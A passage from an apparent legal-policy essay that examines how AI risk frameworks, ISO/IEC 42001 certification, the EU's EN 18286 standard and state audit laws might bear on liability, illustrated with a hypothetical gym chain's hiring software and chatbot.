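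Chance also matters when there are few applicants. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the software passes 30 men and 21 women. The women's pass rate is then 0.70 of the men's, and three more successful women would raise that ratio to 0.80. Even if the software gave every applicant the same chance of passing, a gap at least as large as the one between 30 and 21 would appear about 9% of the time. A result below a fixed threshold is therefore a useful sign that someone should examine the software, but the threshold is a crude definition of fair hiring.

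Coglianese adds that outcome-based rules work badly when the regulated companies differ widely and regulators have little capacity to measure results. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. One numerical limit would hardly suit a gym chain, a bank and a hospital, and many AI risks still have no agreed measure.

### Combining a floor with a process

Some proposals use fixed rules only for the worst cases. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey argues that the same question arises in every area of law that might apply to bad software: "How buggy is too buggy?" Dempsey thinks existing frameworks for secure development can't answer it because they focus on process, while a liability regime should begin with the product.

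Dempsey would therefore set a floor of definite product defects, many of them taken from a list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains under a government contract. A company whose product had one of these defects would fall below the legal minimum, however good its procedures were. It could also be liable for other flaws, but a safe harbor would limit that liability if the company had followed a sound development process.

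Suppose a legislature applied this idea to hiring software and set the floor at a ratio of 0.80. At 0.70, the gym chain would be liable regardless of its documented tolerance of 0.65. If the ratio were 0.85 but the software unfairly marked down applicants who had taken a career break, the chain could use its testing and records to seek the safe harbor. The AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 could be useful at that stage because the law would already have excluded the worst results.

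A floor for AI would be harder to write than one for conventional software. A password left in a program's code is a security weakness in almost any product, but an AI-generated exercise plan that suits a marathon runner could kill a gym member with a heart condition. A list of AI defects would therefore often have to specify the use as well as the output.

Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky would define bad conduct instead of bad products. Their "inverse safe harbor", which Choi describes briefly, would make developers automatically liable for "defined worst practices". Lawmakers would only have to agree on a few things that no careful company would do, not on the best way to build AI. Examples might include selling hiring software without any bias testing and keeping a system in use while it is causing severe harm. NIST already advises against the second.

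A company could avoid everything on such a list and still be careless, so a court would have to judge the remaining cases in the ordinary way. Still, this proposal suits the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 better than a full safe harbor does, because under both documents it is fairly easy to spot a missing step but much harder to tell whether a completed one was good enough.

### Why the EU wrote its own standard

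The European Union had to decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough to support a binding law. Article 17 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for filling in the details, but Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act's final text. CEN could still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, but doing so would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

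CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, wrote a new standard instead, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first harmonized standard for the Act and a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17.

Smith explains that a standard for this purpose may not permit "arbitrary decision making by the provider", and gives choosing from ISO/IEC 42001's list of controls as an example. "Arbitrary" is a little too strong, since a company has to justify its choices in the Statement of Applicability. But the company bases that justification on risk criteria it wrote itself, which is also Choi's main complaint about NIST.

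EN 18286 is also a process-based standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (October 2025), adapts several clauses directly from ISO/IEC 42001 and sets no maximum error rate or minimum selection ratio. Providers must write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but they choose the numbers. The supplier of the gym chain's hiring software could write 0.65 into its test plan under this standard too.

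The supplier would find that number harder to defend under the draft, however. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, which include the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The supplier has to identify the legal requirements that apply to its software, turn them into verifiable features, and test for those features. If it uses its own method instead of a harmonized standard, it needs "objective evidence that each and all essential requirements are met". The draft also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the effect of uncertainty. The supplier could not just reply that 0.65 was within its own risk tolerance, and a regulator could compare the software with the Act and reject the number.

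EN 18286 is usable in law mainly because a statute determines what the process has to achieve. The AI Act does not give a selection ratio for hiring software either, and regulators will still have to exercise judgment, but the supplier no longer has the final say. A US legislature could do the same by writing the required result into a statute and using the AI RMF only as evidence that a company has a system for reaching it. Colorado's 2024 act had part of this structure, but the duty it imposed was reasonable care, which the frameworks were supposed to help define.

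### What the presumption covers

A harmonized standard gains its legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation also identifies which edition applies, which avoids the uncertainty that NIST's revision creates for laws that refer only to "the AI RMF". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital economy regulation, records that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made EN 18286 applicable on October 14, 2026.

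The effect of the citation on Article 17 is less clear than the announcements suggest. An annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft lists the provisions for which compliance would create a presumption of conformity:

- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation
- Article 17(1), on the contents of the quality management system
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after its release

Article 17(1) requires the provider's risk management system to comply with Article 9. The list leaves out Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt the system to their size.

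In a request for standards under the Act, the European Commission described the presumption in Article 40 as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Articles 17 and 72. If that description still holds, only the sentence on technical documentation in the draft's list qualifies for the presumption. Following EN 18286 would then be good evidence that a provider complies with Article 17, but would not create a formal presumption.

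On either reading, the presumption does not extend to the fairness of the hiring software. CEN and CENELEC have been preparing separate standards on bias, data quality, risk management and accuracy, which a supplier would also need to address. Conformity with the Act also does not settle whether someone took due care in a claim for damages. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

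Regulators may make little use of EN 18286 for some time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, including the duty in Article 17 that the standard was written to support.

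## What does an audit or certificate prove?

If the gym chain held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when its chatbot injured a member, its lawyers would want to show the jury the certificate. It would be evidence that an outside auditor had examined how the chain manages AI and found that its practices met the standard. The certificate's weight should depend on what the auditor examined and how free the auditor was to report problems.

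### Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. It doesn't accredit certification bodies either, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. Certification bodies, most of them private firms, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent and impartial. For example, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, Schellman certified AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman.

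In most countries a certification body can operate without accreditation. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, says an unaccredited firm may still be reputable. But no accreditation body has checked its work, so a court has less reason to trust its certificates. Either side in a lawsuit can look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a global database that contains only accredited certificates.

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly new. Anda Bologa reports for CEPA, a think tank, that the UK's accreditation service approved its first certification body for the standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

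### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certification bodies that audit management systems. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of the rules from both standards.

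An auditor must have a university-level education, four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, a year of work with AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Together, the members of an audit team must understand bias, data quality and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

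These are sensible minimums, but someone with one year of AI work might not be able to judge whether the gym chain's tests for dangerous exercise plans were good enough. The team can bring in technical experts, who may advise but not act as auditors. For up to two years after the year of publication, a transitional rule also lets people lead AI audits if they have taken part in three information-security audits instead of three AI audits.

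Some prominent certifications are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits. People who have consulted for a client generally have to wait two years before auditing it. Auditors may not recommend specific solutions. However, the client chooses the certification body and pays its fees.

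### From application to renewal

If the gym chain applies for a certificate covering its exercise chatbot and hiring software, it proposes the scope, and the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This makes it harder to leave out the awkward parts of a system. But the chain could still exclude the hiring software by seeking certification only for the department that runs the chatbot.

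The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review documents such as the AI policy and the risk assessment, and the certification body decides whether to proceed. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe the chain's work and examine its records. Before the audit, the chain must tell the auditors about any confidential material, such as source code or raw data, that it cannot show them. If they can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead.

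Auditors cannot read everything, so they work from samples. Suppose the chain has made 200 changes to its chatbot and skipped the required safety test for ten of them. An auditor who checks 15 changes at random has about a 45% chance of missing all ten. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client that sampling introduces uncertainty. Their report must also carry a disclaimer about it, which a claimant's lawyer could read to the jury.

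If the auditors find a skipped test, they record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a specific requirement. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the certification body must verify that the chain has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable correction plan is enough, so a newly certified company may still have known faults in its management system. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

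The certificate normally lasts three years. In each of the first two years, the certification body conducts a surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the system. It conducts a full audit in the third year. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The client and the certification body normally agree on audit dates, but a complaint or a major change can lead to an unannounced visit.

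AI can change a lot in three years. The chain must report major changes to its management system, but it might not count replacing the chatbot's model as a major change.

### What one certificate covers

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a good example of what a court might see. A-LIGN, a certification body, issued it to Automation Anywhere, a California company that sells automation software, for the three years from October 21, 2025. It covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including AI agents, features that use other companies' language models, and its own models.

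The scope also appears to leave out software that customers run on their own servers, because it refers to products hosted in cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages. The certificate doesn't list the controls the company excluded. It only cites version 1.2 of the Statement of Applicability, from June 2025, which a claimant's lawyer would have to obtain separately.

The lawyer might also ask about the company's roles. The certificate's scope includes homegrown models, but its listed roles are "AI Provider and AI User," not AI producer, which is the term in ISO and IEC standards for an organization that develops AI. The Statement of Applicability might explain why.

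The most important thing Automation Anywhere's certificate leaves out is how well the company's products work. The certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" certification of the company's products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorize the labeling of products. If one of the company's agents paid a fraudulent invoice, the certificate would be evidence of how the company managed AI, but not of whether the agent was safe to use.

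Certificate scopes also vary a lot between companies. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, while Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. A court told only that a company "is certified" doesn't know whether the certificate covers the system in dispute.

### Proving compliance with the AI RMF

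NIST offers no certificate for the AI RMF, so a company that has to show "substantial compliance" with a NIST framework, as in Texas, must rely on other evidence, most obviously its own records. It could also hire an outside assessor, but the AI RMF has no accreditation system for assessors and no official rule on how much they must examine. In a trial, expert witnesses would probably go through the framework item by item and argue over how many gaps a company can have and still substantially comply.

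An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help because the standard overlaps with the NIST framework, but the certification body would not have audited the company against NIST's text. Ordinary records may sometimes be better evidence than a certificate. If the gym chain kept dated results from testing its chatbot on heart patients' requests, the jury would learn more about the member's injury from those results than from proof of a well-run management system.

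### Does certification cure vagueness?

Choi's main complaint about NIST's frameworks is that a company can comply by documenting what it already does. Certification partly addresses this, because an outsider checks whether the company does what its documents describe. The auditors can also question the plan itself, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to ensure that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls. If the gym chain's assessment of its hiring software ignored discrimination, a competent auditor should object.

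The auditor has much less basis for objecting to the chain's minimum of 0.65 for the ratio of women's to men's pass rates, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to compare that minimum with. The auditor can check that management approved the minimum, that the chain ran the test, and that the result met the minimum.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company follows its own written policies and procedures. They also consider whether its management system enables it to meet its legal obligations, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Certification therefore gives a court more reason to believe that a company followed its plan, but it doesn't make the plan much stricter. This is useful to a defendant whose opponent argues that it did not follow its safety policies.

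### Who pays the auditor?

Even this limited assurance depends on honest auditors, and some of the best evidence about auditors' honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to undergo environmental audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves.

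The researchers put 233 of 473 plants under a different audit system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

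The trial changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. It is still a serious warning for ISO/IEC 42001, where the client also selects and pays the auditor. Lenient findings may be harder to detect in an AI audit, because a judgment about a risk assessment is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. Accreditation bodies can send observers to audits, which helps, but a certification body still has a commercial reason to keep its clients happy.

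*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare adopters of ISO 9001, the quality standard whose structure ISO/IEC 42001 shares, with similar companies that had not adopted it. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and earnings per worker grew faster.

The results on injuries, which matter more for negligence, were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching also cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification.

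No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF appears to exist. A court that treated a certificate as a sign of safer AI would be relying on a plausible but untested assumption.

### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. EU law required an outside body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP used the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone.

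Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

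French courts have been tougher on TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 the Court of Cassation overturned an appeal ruling that had cleared the company. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

An AI company could deceive its auditors in much the same way, by showing them test results for one model and selling another. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might not catch this, since the auditors do not have to test the model themselves. The EU responded to the scandal with stricter rules for medical devices, which now require unannounced audits at least once every five years. ISO/IEC 42006 does require certifiers to have insurance or a similar arrangement that covers their liability for personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' turnover.

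### Audits that go further

Management-system certification can also be part of a stricter audit. ISO (2025) notes in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a certificate can be used in a separate scheme for certifying AI products. Some legislators want to require outside audits, at least for developers of the most advanced models.

Illinois has gone furthest. From January 1, 2028, SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. Law firms disagree about what the auditor must check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with all of the act's obligations and includes an assessment of the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing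 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. On Skadden's and Latham's broader readings, the auditor would also have to check compliance with duties such as reporting safety incidents.

On any of these readings, the auditor will spend much of the audit checking whether a developer follows its own plan, as under ISO/IEC 42001. But the Illinois act gives the developer less freedom to decide what the plan contains. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the plan must address subjects including cybersecurity, measures to reduce catastrophic risks, and the dangers of using frontier models inside the company. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer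 must also publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit report, by contrast, normally stays confidential.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, adds that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. These protections are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

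California and Virginia have begun work on rules for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations, which would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system.

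Most of what these auditors would check in an AI system has yet to be decided, and deciding it well will be hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

An earlier version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let a developer sued over an injury rely on a certification of its model by a state-designated private body. That body would have checked the model against a risk-reduction plan that the body wrote and the attorney general reviewed. The safe-harbor bills in Maryland, Vermont and Illinois also called for audits of the AI system itself.

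This kind of protection would make the choice of auditor much more important. Companies already pay for certificates that reassure their customers, and a certificate that could defeat an injured person's claim would be worth far more to them. A legislature that offered this protection would have good reason to copy the Gujarat trial by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.
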